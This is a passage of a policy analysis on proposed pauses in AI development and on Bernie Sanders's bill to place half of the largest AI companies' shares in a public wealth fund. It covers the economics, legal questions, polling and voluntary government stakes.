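Governments could respond by lowering the limit every year, but they would then have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. MIRI's draft avoids this by also restricting research on more efficient training. Scher and colleagues admit they dislike the idea but think a pause would fail without it.

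Research is much harder to inspect than a data center. The draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, on the theory that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Monitoring them might be manageable for a few years, but counting human experts would become less useful once AI systems could do the research. The rules would also stop scientists from studying or discussing some ideas, which is a serious drawback in a free society. Sobel's bill is narrower and would ban only research that AI carries out with substantial autonomy.

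### Whether progress would pile up behind a pause

Some critics argue that a pause would increase the danger once it ended. Chips and ideas would accumulate while companies waited, and the companies would then use them to train a system far more powerful than any before it.

The size of the jump when a pause ends depends on what the pause covers. Suppose that each year the computing power available for the largest training run normally quadruples and better algorithms triple what each chip can achieve. After a two-year pause on large training runs alone, companies could train a model with 144 times as much effective computation as before (4² × 3²). If the pause also stopped growth in the supply of chips, the figure would be 9 times (3²). If it stopped research on algorithms too, there would be no jump.

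By this measure, the training pause in the superintelligence bill is the riskiest design because it does not limit the supply of chips. Under the data center bill, mostly ideas would accumulate during the pause. MIRI's draft would let very few chips or ideas accumulate, which is one reason it is so intrusive.

Even the 144-fold jump would only take developers to the level they would have reached after two years without a pause. They would lose the chance to learn from the models they would otherwise have released along the way.

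The example probably exaggerates the jump, because researchers need large experiments to find out which ideas work at full scale. A government could also lift the limit gradually. Tripling the permitted computation every three months would spread even a 144-fold increase over about 15 months. The superintelligence bill does not require gradual steps, but the department it would create could impose them when it approves development plans. The worry about stored progress is therefore a weak reason to reject all pauses, though it does justify planning carefully how a pause ends.

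### Trading growth against the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones offered a simple way to compare the benefits of AI with the risk of extinction. In his basic example, AI makes people's consumption grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. If people stop using AI, growth stops. People value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year, a figure based on how much they will pay to avoid small risks of death.

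At first, another year of AI is worth the risk. The gain is 10 percent of a year's consumption, and the expected loss is 1 percent of six years' consumption, or 6 percent. As people grow richer, they have more to lose, so the same risk costs them more. Jones first assumes that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. On that assumption, people should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, which takes 40 years:

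(10 − 6) ÷ 0.10 = 40 years

By then people consume 55 times as much as at the start, and humanity has run a one-in-three risk of extinction to get there.

Small changes in the assumptions reverse the advice. If the annual risk is 2 percent, the expected loss is 12 percent from the start and people should never use the technology. If each doubling of consumption adds less to well-being than the one before, as many economists think, they might stop after four or five years, at a total risk of about 4 percent. Jones also found that people would rationally accept much larger risks if AI helped them live much longer, because it would then also save lives.

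Nobody can measure the annual risk well enough to choose between these answers. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, according to Common Dreams. That is slightly more than 1 percent a year, close to the figure in Jones's example, but other experts give estimates many times higher or lower.

Jones's model concerns when to stop for good, but its numbers can also be used to estimate roughly how much a one-year pause would have to reduce the risk of extinction to be worthwhile. If the pause left consumption 10 percent lower in every later year than it would otherwise have been, it would have to cut the total chance of extinction by more than about 1.7 percentage points (0.10 ÷ 6). A pause that only postponed the same gamble would fail this test, because it would not change the risk. A pause would help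 only if researchers used the time well to solve safety problems, or governments used it well to build institutions.

### Two earlier pauses in science

In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, a new method of joining genes from different organisms. They worried that bacteria might acquire resistance to antibiotics or genes from viruses that cause tumors. The request had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, scientists everywhere followed it. About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into guidelines the following year.

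The second pause was official. In October 2014, the US government stopped funding gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious. The order halted about 20 projects, though officials later exempted around half. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the government introduced a new process for reviewing such experiments before paying for them. Laboratories with private or foreign money could carry on throughout.

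Both pauses covered a short list of experiments and ended once there were rules for doing them more safely. Asilomar also shows that scientists in several countries will sometimes stop together without inspectors. But these scientists were a small community, mostly working with public money, and a few months' delay did them little harm. The biotechnology industry barely existed then, and Genentech, one of its first companies, opened only in 1976. The AI companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars and would lose customers by stopping.

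The gain-of-function pause is closer to an American AI pause in that it bound only one country's government. But it relied on control of research funding, and Washington has no such control over private AI companies. Neither case tested whether rival powers will keep a promise when breaking it could bring a large military or commercial advantage. Arms control is a better guide to that question, and it has usually needed verification.

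### What the public would accept

Polls show strong support for slowing AI, but support for a pause depends heavily on the alternative. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the plan that became the superintelligence bill. According to Common Dreams, 68 percent supported pausing advanced AI temporarily and banning superintelligence permanently, while 25 percent opposed this. Support was 72 percent among Democrats and 63 percent among Republicans.

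AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June about a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proved them safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 percent to 17, but preferred mandatory safety and security standards to the ban by 66 percent to 21. Most therefore seem willing to accept a pause if the only alternative is no regulation, but would rather have mandatory standards.

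In the same survey, however, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. Taken literally, that is a moratorium on superintelligence. People may like the idea more when a question describes it as a condition than when it describes it as a ban. Respondents also tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, so 82 percent is probably somewhat too high.

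Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 US adults that autumn. It defined superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". Thirty percent of respondents thought nobody should ever develop it. Just under two-thirds supported an "immediate pause until safety is proven" and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, so many evidently supported both. Yet 59 percent considered competing with other countries a good reason to develop superhuman AI.

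In December 2025, Balara (2025) reported on a poll for Fox News in which eight in ten registered voters favored developing AI carefully to manage the risks, while two in ten favored developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries such as China. Careful development does not necessarily mean a halt. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

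These results are evidence against the claim that the public has consented to the present race, but they do not show that it would consent to a long pause. People give up nothing by supporting a pause in a survey, whereas in a real one some would lose their jobs and others would miss out on a better medical treatment. The surveys also cover only Americans, although an uncontrolled AI would endanger people everywhere, including in countries whose governments are not part of the negotiations.

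The Argument reported that its political data director thinks AI's dangers stay theoretical for voters until they affect voters' own lives, after which opinion can change quickly. The July break-in does not seem to have had that effect. In February, 63 percent of adults said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In October, 64 percent said it was developing "too fast" in a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

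## The bill to give the public half of the largest AI companies

Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), S. 4825 in the U.S. Senate, on June 18, between his data center bill in March and his superintelligence bill in September. It would let the largest AI companies keep building AI but give the public half of their shares. The shares would go into a sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned fund that holds investments for the public's benefit. The fund would send money to Americans, and a federal commission would use the fund's votes and board seats to influence the companies.

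The idea comes from *Sharing the Algorithm*, in which the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz proposed that AI companies pay a one-time tax in shares instead of cash. They did not want the public to have a controlling stake, and they left open the rate, which Sanders set at 50 percent.

### How a company would hand over half its shares

A company would have to pay the tax by issuing new shares, not with existing ones, until the fund owned half of the total. A company with 100 shares would issue 100 more, which would halve every existing owner's percentage. If a company had several classes of shares, the fund would get half of each, including any founders' shares with extra votes. The bill would override company rules that limit the number of shares or require approval for new ones.

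Whenever the company later issued shares to investors or staff, it would have to give the fund the same number. If it gave its engineers 10 shares, it would issue 10 more to the fund, bringing the total to 220. This would apply even to share awards promised before the law passed.

The government's stake could rise above 50 percent, although *An End to AI Competition?*, from the center-right think tank American Action Forum, describes it as permanently fixed at that level. If the fund and private shareholders each held 100 shares and the company bought back and canceled 20 of the private ones, the fund would own 100 of the remaining 180, or about 56 percent. The penalty for underpaying the tax would also raise the fund's stake, to at least 60 percent.

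### Who would have to pay

The tax would apply to any company that earns more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, AI hardware, large models or robots that use AI. A model would count as large if its training took at least 10²⁵ operations. The Treasury would adjust that number every year as training methods improved.

The bill would reach far beyond the largest AI companies, although Sanders presents it as a tax on them. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* lists Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX among the companies affected, and R Street's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* adds Dell, IBM and Tesla. Since the bill covers activities "related to" AI data centers, it might also cover a construction firm that builds them or a utility that powers them. It also covers robotics, which could include a maker of self-driving tractors.

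The threshold is abrupt. A company with receipts of $199 million would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would give up half its shares. If investors valued the second company at 20 times its receipts, about $4 billion, the extra $2 million in receipts would cost its shareholders $2 billion. Many startups would probably hold back their growth, or sell themselves to a larger company for cash before reaching the threshold.

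Companies with businesses besides AI would get 90 days to separate the two. The AI company could not invest in or lend to other businesses, or share directors or form joint ventures with them. Large companies usually take a year or more to spin off a division, and Google's AI now runs inside its search engine and email. Axios compares the task to separating online from offline business in 1998.

This rule would bar any entity with another business from holding an AI company, which probably goes further than Sanders intends. Microsoft might have to give up its stake in OpenAI, and a strict court could apply the rule to pension funds and venture capital firms too. Congress could fix this by replacing "held" with "controlled".

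### Half the votes, and directors who need not seek profit

A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury, would control the fund's shares. The president would appoint its seven members from lists written by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would have to confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party. Members would serve five-year terms. They could not own any part of a covered company, or work for one in the five years after serving.

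Half the votes would let the commission block any decision that needs a majority, and often choose the whole board. In a contested election at most American companies, the candidates with the most votes win, and some small shareholders never vote. If the fund and private owners each held 100 votes and private owners cast only 80 of theirs, the fund could fill every seat. Private owners could reliably prevent this only where founders or a few large investors held nearly all the other votes. Sanders wrote in the New York Times of "equal representation on each company's board", but the bill tells the commission to take as many seats as its shares allow.

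Directors must ordinarily act in the interests of the company and its shareholders, who can sue them if they don't. The fund's directors would instead have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the other owners' expense. They could refuse to replace 5,000 workers with AI, or hold back a model until safety tests were complete, and shareholders could not sue over either decision, even if it cost the company a billion dollars.

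The bill does not rank these goals, which will often conflict. A quick release might keep a company solvent but put the public at risk. High returns are not among the goals, although the payments to the public depend on them.

The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter, so the public could see how it used their shares. They would learn less about what happened in board meetings. The bill requires an annual report on the actions of commissioners who sit on company boards, but as drafted the report would cover nobody, because another clause bars commissioners from sitting on those boards.

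### Where the $1,000 would come from

Sanders's Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that a 5 percent annual dividend could pay everyone in the country more than $1,000. The arithmetic is correct:

5% × $7 trillion = $350 billion

$350 billion ÷ 340 million people ≈ $1,030 each

That is less than a typical full-time worker earns in a week, and checks of that size would use up the whole payout. The bill also lists health care, education and housing as uses for the money. Congress would have to approve the spending each year and could decide to send no checks.

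The $7 trillion estimate uses current share prices, but investors would probably pay less for a company whose directors could put other goals ahead of profit. If prices fell by 30 percent, the payment would drop to about $720. Because the fund would own half of the companies, it would bear half of any fall in their value, though taxpayers would have paid nothing for the shares. Sanders's office, however, says that the companies would bear any losses, not the government.

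Turning shares into cash is the harder problem. Avi-Yonah points out in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* that AI companies do not typically pay dividends. The fund could use its votes to demand them, but private shareholders would receive the same amount per share, so a payout of $350 billion would require $700 billion in dividends. That is more than the projected AI investment in the United States for the year, which the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) puts at roughly $600 billion. Some of the companies have no profits to distribute. R Street cites leaked accounts showing that OpenAI's operating loss in 2025 was 160 percent, presumably of its revenue.

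Alternatively, the fund could sell 5 percent of its shares each year. Its stake in each company would fall below half immediately and reach about a quarter after 14 years. Bearer-Friend and Polcz write in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that the fund could sell shares regularly without weakening its influence, but that would be true only for a few years.

It is unclear whether the fund could sell its shares. Under the bill, no distribution "shall require the sale" of them, which Axios reads as a ban on selling. The words could also mean only that Congress may not order a payment so large that the fund has to sell shares, leaving the commission free to sell when it chooses.

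In their original article, Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggested borrowing against the shares, but the bill does not mention this. If the fund borrowed $350 billion a year at 5 percent interest, it would owe about $4.4 trillion after ten years. That might be manageable if the shares had doubled in value, but a crash could leave the fund owing more than its assets were worth. Without large sales or loans, the early payments would probably be much smaller than $1,000.

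### Why Norway and Alaska could pay

Sanders cites Norway and Alaska as models, but both started with cash from oil, which they invested in a wide range of assets that they can sell a little at a time. DeHaven (2026), in *Trump Opened the Door for Sanders’s Sovereign Wealth Fund*, objects that these governments already owned or controlled the resource and did not take shares from private companies. Sanders replies that AI is also a public resource, because its makers built it from what everyone has written and made.

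Even if he is right about that, the AI fund would be riskier than Norway's, which is worth roughly $2 trillion and owns only about 1.5 percent of the average listed company in the world. The AI fund would own half of each company in a single industry, so a collapse in AI shares that would hurt Norway's fund could ruin the American one.

Alaska's fund holds $91 billion and has paid residents a dividend since 1982. The amount varies widely, from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025, and is $1,200 for 2026 (Schena, 2026, *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*). Alaska also uses the fund to support its budget when oil prices fall, so dividends and public services draw on the same money. Under the bill, Congress would likewise have to choose each year between paying residents and funding public services.

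Some people worry that regular payments discourage work. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu tested this by comparing Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had similar employment before Alaska's dividend began. The dividend had no effect on the share of people with jobs, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggested that some people worked less, while others found jobs because Alaskans spent the money locally. Since the proposed payment is about the same size as Alaska's, it would probably not reduce employment much either. A payment large enough to replace lost wages might have a different effect.

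Norway's experience is less encouraging for people who want the public's shares to change how companies behave. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, argue that Norway's holdings in oil companies have not made those companies greener, and that dependence on them has held back the government's climate policy. (Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, is not the senator.) The AI commission's explicit social goals would help, but once millions of people expected a check, the commission would be under pressure to protect the companies' profits.

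### The claim that AI belongs to everyone

The bill's findings call AI "a public resource" that gets its value from "humanity's collective intelligence", including books, songs, computer code and conversations. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Sanders concludes that everyone should share in the wealth.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz add that lawsuits cannot remedy this. A novelist may be able to show that a developer copied her book, but millions of people contributed posts and photographs that are individually worth almost nothing. A tax can compensate all of them together. A settlement with Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, set a small precedent by giving a 23 percent stake in the company to the people whose photographs it had collected from the internet.

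The law professor Ilya Somin replies in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* that this argument could justify confiscating almost anything, since houses, cars and refrigerators also depend on knowledge from earlier generations. He thinks creators whose work AI companies used illegally should sue for damages, because a public fund would pay them no more than anyone else.

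Somin overlooks an important difference. A refrigerator maker applies general knowledge of physics, whereas an AI developer copies billions of particular works, often without permission. That copying is a good reason for developers to pay something, but the bill doesn't match that reason closely. It would take half of a company that makes networking equipment and has never trained a model, and it would pay nothing to people outside the United States, who wrote much of the training material. The copying also doesn't explain why the public's share should be 50 percent rather than 5.

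### Insurance against falling wages

Supporters also expect AI to shift income from workers to the owners of AI companies. If it does, the government will collect less tax on wages just when more people need help. Public shares would be a kind of insurance, since they would gain value if workers lost income this way. If AI turned out to be less useful, the shares would pay little, but fewer people would have lost their jobs.

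The public may not need this insurance. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, found no evidence of widespread disruption to the labor market as of July 2026. But insurance is of little use if the government buys it after the loss, and half of a company would cost far more once the company has become profitable.

Taxes could achieve much the same result. The federal government already takes 21 percent of corporate profits, and Avi-Yonah reports that the economist Dean Baker compares this to a partnership between the government and each company. If the public also owned half of the largest AI companies, it would have a claim on half of the remaining 79 percent, bringing its share of their profits to about 60 percent. Congress could get the same share by raising the tax rate on AI companies, without taking any shareholder votes. Sanders and Schneier prefer taxes for this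 reason and mention Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposal to tax data centers' energy use.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that income taxes arrive late, because young technology companies often report losses for years. Their tax would also reach foreign investors, such as a Saudi fund with a stake in an American AI company, because it would dilute all owners equally, including American savers. Eight technology companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, make up more than 40 percent of the value of the S&P 500 index. Suppose someone has $100,000 in retirement savings in an S&P 500 fund, and half of the eight companies' value comes from AI businesses covered by the bill. She would lose about $10,000 and need almost ten years of full payments to recover it. A person with no savings would lose nothing and receive the same check, so the plan would still move much wealth from richer people to poorer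 ones.

### A tax or a taking

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without just compensation. If a court ruled that the share transfer was a taking, the government would have to pay for the shares. By Sanders's estimate, that would cost $7 trillion, more than the federal government collects in taxes in a year. Having to pay for the shares would also defeat the purpose of the bill.

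Somin considers the bill an obvious taking. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter*, the Supreme Court found a taking when New York made a landlord give up a small part of her roof for a cable box, so it hardly matters that the bill would leave owners with half. He also argues that if calling a seizure a tax made it legal, the government could take anyone's house by calling the seizure a tax payable in land-use rights.

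Bearer-Friend and Polcz rely on the government's broad power to tax. In *Leonard v. Earle* (1929), the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax from oyster packers in oyster shells, reasoning that the state could have demanded the same value in money. Bearer-Friend and Polcz also argue that issuing new shares lowers the value of existing shares without confiscating them.

The point about new shares is weak, because an owner whose shares lose half their value is no better off than one who hands over half of them. The oyster case helps the bill more, but shells are interchangeable and carry no votes. Courts are more likely to find a taking when the government demands a particular piece of property that money cannot replace, and the bill would not let a company pay in cash. Sanders has also said he wants the shares for the control they bring.

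Other features make the bill look more like a tax. It would apply to every company that meets a general description, and Congress could spend the proceeds on a wide range of public needs. Non-voting shares, or a choice between shares and cash, would make the bill easier to defend, but the public would lose much of its control.

Opponents could also argue that the tax is an unconstitutional "direct" tax. The Constitution requires direct taxes, such as taxes on land, to fall on each state in proportion to its population, which would be impossible here because the companies are concentrated in a few states. The bill calls its tax an excise, a tax on an activity, which is exempt from this rule. But the amount depends on the ownership of the whole company, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz themselves expect people to see the tax as a property tax in economic effect. No court has ruled on a federal tax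 quite like this one.

### What investors would do

The bill uses gross receipts only to determine which companies are covered, and the tax itself would not cost them any cash. R Street is therefore mistaken in claiming that the bill would tax gross receipts and leave companies with less money for research. Once the fund owned half of a company, it would bear half the cost of any project paid for out of revenue and receive half the gain, so private owners would still have a reason to approve good projects.

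The matching rule is a much bigger problem. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, half of it owned by the fund, and wants to sell shares to pay for a $10 billion project. New investors will want shares worth what they pay, and the fund must get just as many for free. If the project adds exactly $10 billion to the company's value, the result is:

| Owner | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Public fund | $50 billion | $55 billion |
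| Existing private owners | $50 billion | $45 billion |
| New investors | none | $10 billion |
| Whole company | $100 billion | $110 billion |

The existing private owners lose $5 billion on a project that should have left them no worse off. They would break even only if the project were worth $20 billion, twice its cost. Private owners would therefore reject many worthwhile projects, or pay for them with loans, which the rule does not cover. The added debt would make the companies more likely to fail in a downturn.

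Forced separation would make this worse. Google can pay for AI research with advertising revenue, but its separated AI company would have to earn or raise that money itself. Each time it sold shares, it would have to give the public an equal number.

Without the rule, a company could shrink the public's stake to almost nothing by issuing hundreds of cheap shares to insiders. But Congress could prevent that by requiring a match only when a company issued shares for less than they were worth.

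Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept that their tax would reduce investment, but think AI is profitable enough for the effect to be tolerable. But they were defending a one-time tax at an unspecified rate, without a matching rule or a controlling stake. A Hoover Institution essay argues that the value of AI, unlike that of oil in the ground, depends on people continuing to invest in it. This is a serious objection to the bill's design, but a weaker one to public ownership in general, since a small stake without a matching rule would change investors' decisions much less.

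### One owner for every rival

The fund would own half of each company, including competitors such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose OpenAI could raise its profit by $2 billion by cutting its prices, but the cut would cost Anthropic $3 billion. OpenAI's other shareholders would want the cut. The fund would gain $1 billion from its stake in OpenAI and lose $1.5 billion from its stake in Anthropic, so it would be better off if OpenAI kept its prices high.

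The same investment funds already own shares in many rival companies. The economists José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated that such common ownership had made American airfares 3 to 7 percent higher, though other economists dispute their result. The AI fund's stakes would be several times larger than those of almost any investment fund, and its directors would sit on every board.

The bill forbids the commission to use its votes in ways that coordinate competitors' conduct. It also makes fair competition one of the commission's goals, so the commission would not simply pursue the highest total profit. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban on coordination when all the fund's directors have the same instructions. Coordination would be hard to prove if directors reached the same decision separately at five companies.

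The ban could also get in the way of safety. A common owner could in theory solve the prisoner's dilemma among AI companies by having them all slow down together. Sanders says that the American people "must have the ability to slow it down". But if the commission made OpenAI and Anthropic both delay their next models, it would probably violate the ban on coordinating competitors. Congress would need to add an exception for safety.

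### A president's power over the commission

Americans have worried about the government as a shareholder since at least the 1930s. The original Social Security law of 1935 would have built up large reserves, and officials considered investing them in private companies. According to the Hoover Institution, Senator Arthur Vandenberg, business groups and many supporters of the New Deal feared that this would give Washington too much power over business. Congress limited the reserves to government bonds.

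Sanders tries to keep politics out of the commission by letting the president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Eleven days after he introduced the bill, the Supreme Court struck down the same kind of protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the 6–3 decision overruled a precedent from 1935. The majority held that officials who exercise executive power must answer to the president, who can therefore fire them at will. President Trump had written to the dismissed commissioners that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities (DLA Piper, 2026). His letters did not accuse them of misconduct.

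Bearer-Friend and Polcz say the AI commission is modeled on the Federal Reserve. The Fed's governors kept their protection in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day. But Jones Day (2026) calls that exception narrow and notes that it rests on the long history of independent monetary policy. A new AI fund would have no such history.

The commission's lawyers could argue that it only manages investments. It would not write regulations, judge cases or sue anyone, which were the powers the Court emphasized. But the Court also said that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate "against private parties". Using shares obtained by law to make private companies pursue goals set by Congress fits that description fairly well, so the protection would probably not survive.

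Without protection from removal, a president could fire commissioners whose votes the president disliked and use their replacements to gain great influence over most of the country's AI companies. The Senate and the congressional lists would still limit the choice of replacements, but the lists might also face a legal challenge, because the Constitution gives the president the power to nominate. After the June ruling, Sanders's supporters need to answer Somin's question of whether they would want someone like Trump to control the AI industry.

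Congress could reduce the danger by requiring five of the seven commissioners to agree on any vote. Since no party could hold more than four seats, at least one member from outside the largest party would have to approve. A president could still leave enough seats empty to stop the commission from using its votes. The public would lose its say, but that would be much safer than letting one person use the votes.

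Avi-Yonah instead recommends a "golden share", a single share that gives its holder special powers over certain decisions. Britain and other countries have used golden shares to regulate privatized utilities. A golden share would give the government control without half the profits, but it would not settle who uses that control.

Even an independent commission would face political pressure. R Street expects presidents to push companies for higher payouts before elections. Avi-Yonah sees a risk that voters would blame the government for any harm caused by a company it half owned. The government would also regulate companies whose profits it shared.

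R Street also worries that lenders would expect a rescue if an AI company failed, and so would let it take more risks. The bill forbids the fund from bailing out AI companies, but Congress could still rescue them with other money. Congress rescued the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008 even though their debt carried a notice that the government did not guarantee it.

### Support in the polls

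In June, the research firm Verasight asked 1,690 American adults whether AI companies should have to transfer half their stock to a public fund, and 69 percent said yes, according to The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half*. Support was 64 percent among people who were told that the plan came from Sanders, according to InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows* (2026). Even in that group, 48 percent of Republicans were in favor. Verasight found the most support, 81 percent, among adults under 30.

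The idea looks less popular when people can choose from a list. A separate Verasight survey that month let respondents select every AI policy they would ask lawmakers to adopt. The top choice, a tax on AI that would pay people a dividend, was selected by only 39.9 percent, according to Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI*. That option did not involve public ownership, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, many people who approve of a plan when asked about it would not ask for it themselves.

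Some industry leaders also support a public stake, though not the one in the bill. The bill's findings quote OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk as supporters of an AI wealth fund, but Musk's quotation is about checks from the government and does not mention ownership. According to Fortune (2026), Sam Altman told Sanders in a private meeting that he wanted the public to own part of the AI companies but could not support 50 percent. Altman and Trump have since indicated that the administration is working on a voluntary plan, according to Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who expect it to give the public no vote in the companies.

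## Voluntary government stakes in AI companies

A government can also get shares in AI companies by agreement. A company might donate them, sell them, or hand them over in return for public funding. According to Axios' *Trump: U.S. stake in AI giants "could be a beautiful thing"* (2026), people in Washington have talked about stakes of 1 to 5 percent. Senator Sanders would take far more, 50 percent, by law. The Trump administration has already made many voluntary deals in other industries. Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026) reports that the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimates that the administration holds stakes in roughly 20 companies.

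### What the government paid for a tenth of Intel

The best-known deal is with Intel, an American chipmaker that had fallen behind its rivals. On August 22, 2025, President Trump announced that the government had taken 9.9 percent of the company. Intel issued new shares at $20.47 each, which was below the market price:

433.3 million shares × $20.47 ≈ $8.9 billion

The Trump administration bought the Intel shares with grant money that had been awarded but not yet paid, so the government spent no new money. The Biden administration had awarded Intel nearly $8 billion under the CHIPS Act of 2022, which funds chip factories in the United States, and the Defense Department had added about $3 billion. Harrell (2025), in *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*, notes that Intel got the money sooner and that the Commerce Department released the company from its obligations under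 the grant as far as the law allowed. In exchange for the shares, the government therefore gave up much of its power to insist on the factories, as well as the $8.9 billion.

The government's passive stake in Intel gives it no board seat or right to inside information, and it agreed to vote with the board on most questions. That promise favors the current managers, because a tenth of the votes will be cast against other shareholders who try to replace them. The government can buy another 5 percent at $20 a share, but only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip manufacturing business.

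The CHIPS Act neither allows nor forbids the government to take shares in companies. In 2022 the Senate did not adopt an amendment by Sanders and Elizabeth Warren that would have required companies to give the government shares, or rights to buy them, in return for grants. Harrell thinks the administration probably relied on a clause that lets the Commerce Department make contracts and "other transactions" on terms it considers appropriate. He calls this reading expansive but not implausible.

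Intel's consent probably protects the deal more than the wording does. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, their owners sued and won, but a company that has agreed to a deal has little reason to challenge it. Another party has sued over the Intel stake, arguing that Congress must authorize government part-ownership of a public company. Patterson and Mallaby also mention a House bill that would approve the existing stakes retroactively, in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*.

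The stake has done very well as an investment. Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400 percent by July 2026, making the government's holding worth more than $40 billion. Part of the rise came from a general rally in chip stocks, though Mallaby notes that Intel far outperformed the industry's index. The government has not sold its shares, so the gain is only on paper. The CHIPS Act was also supposed to create jobs, but Intel has cut about 15 percent of its workforce since the deal.

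The administration could not simply repeat this with an AI company, because there are no unpaid grants to convert. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports that a deal would probably need an act of Congress. The American Action Forum's *AI: Brought to You by the Feds?* points out that even if a company gave its shares away, Congress would have to set up a fund, choose an agency to hold the shares, and decide when to sell them and how to spend the proceeds.

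### What OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in its paper *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*. The fund would invest in AI companies and distribute the proceeds to citizens, according to a Reuters explainer in The Financial Express. It would cover everyone, including people who own no investments. The paper doesn't specify where the initial money would come from and says companies and policymakers should work that out together. On its page for the paper, OpenAI describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

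Anthropic's plan, published in June, relies on individual investment accounts. The federal government already provides such accounts for children, called Trump Accounts. By law, they can hold only funds that track the broad US stock market, according to the White House's *Landmark Dell Gift Supercharges Trump Accounts for America’s Kids* (2025). Anthropic (2026) wants to extend the accounts to young adults and to workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, and eventually to all working-age adults. It also wants to let shares in AI companies help fund them. The company admits that the accounts would grow too slowly to help people who lose their jobs soon.

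The existing accounts are limited to broad funds, but they can still invest in AI through those funds. Index funds already own Nvidia and Microsoft, and they can buy an AI developer's shares once it is listed on the stock market and joins the index.

According to Gizmodo, Anthropic lists a public fund with stakes in AI companies, alongside a basic income, as one idea to study in case the labor market gets much worse. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested paying for a basic income with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains, Fortune (2026) reported. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has mostly proposed taxes and accounts rather than government-held shares.

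### The White House talks

Sam Altman had been pitching a government stake to the administration for about a year before the idea became public. According to PYMNTS, the news site NOTUS reported in early June that officials were talking to several leading AI companies about voluntarily giving up shares, which could pay for public programs or dividends to citizens. On June 5 Trump confirmed his interest, telling reporters that a stake "almost becomes a partnership with the American public" and that he would soon meet the companies.

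The only specific offer reported came from OpenAI. At the start of July the Financial Times said the company had proposed giving the government a 5 percent stake. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the talks were very preliminary, and OpenAI hoped that other companies would give similar stakes. None had indicated that it would, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). On July 9 Altman said the reports about OpenAI's offer contained "a lot of inaccuracies", according to Smillie's *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* (2026).

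The Congressional Research Service found that, as of July, nobody had released details of the White House discussions. No agreement appears to have followed by early December.

### What a small stake would be worth

Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* gives the example of a 2 percent stake in a company worth $3 trillion:

2% × $3 trillion = $60 billion

$60 billion ÷ 340 million people ≈ $175 each

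People would get that $175 only once, and only if the government sold the shares. If it kept them and paid out 5 percent of their value each year, each person would get about $9 annually. The $60 billion total is roughly what the federal government spends in three days.

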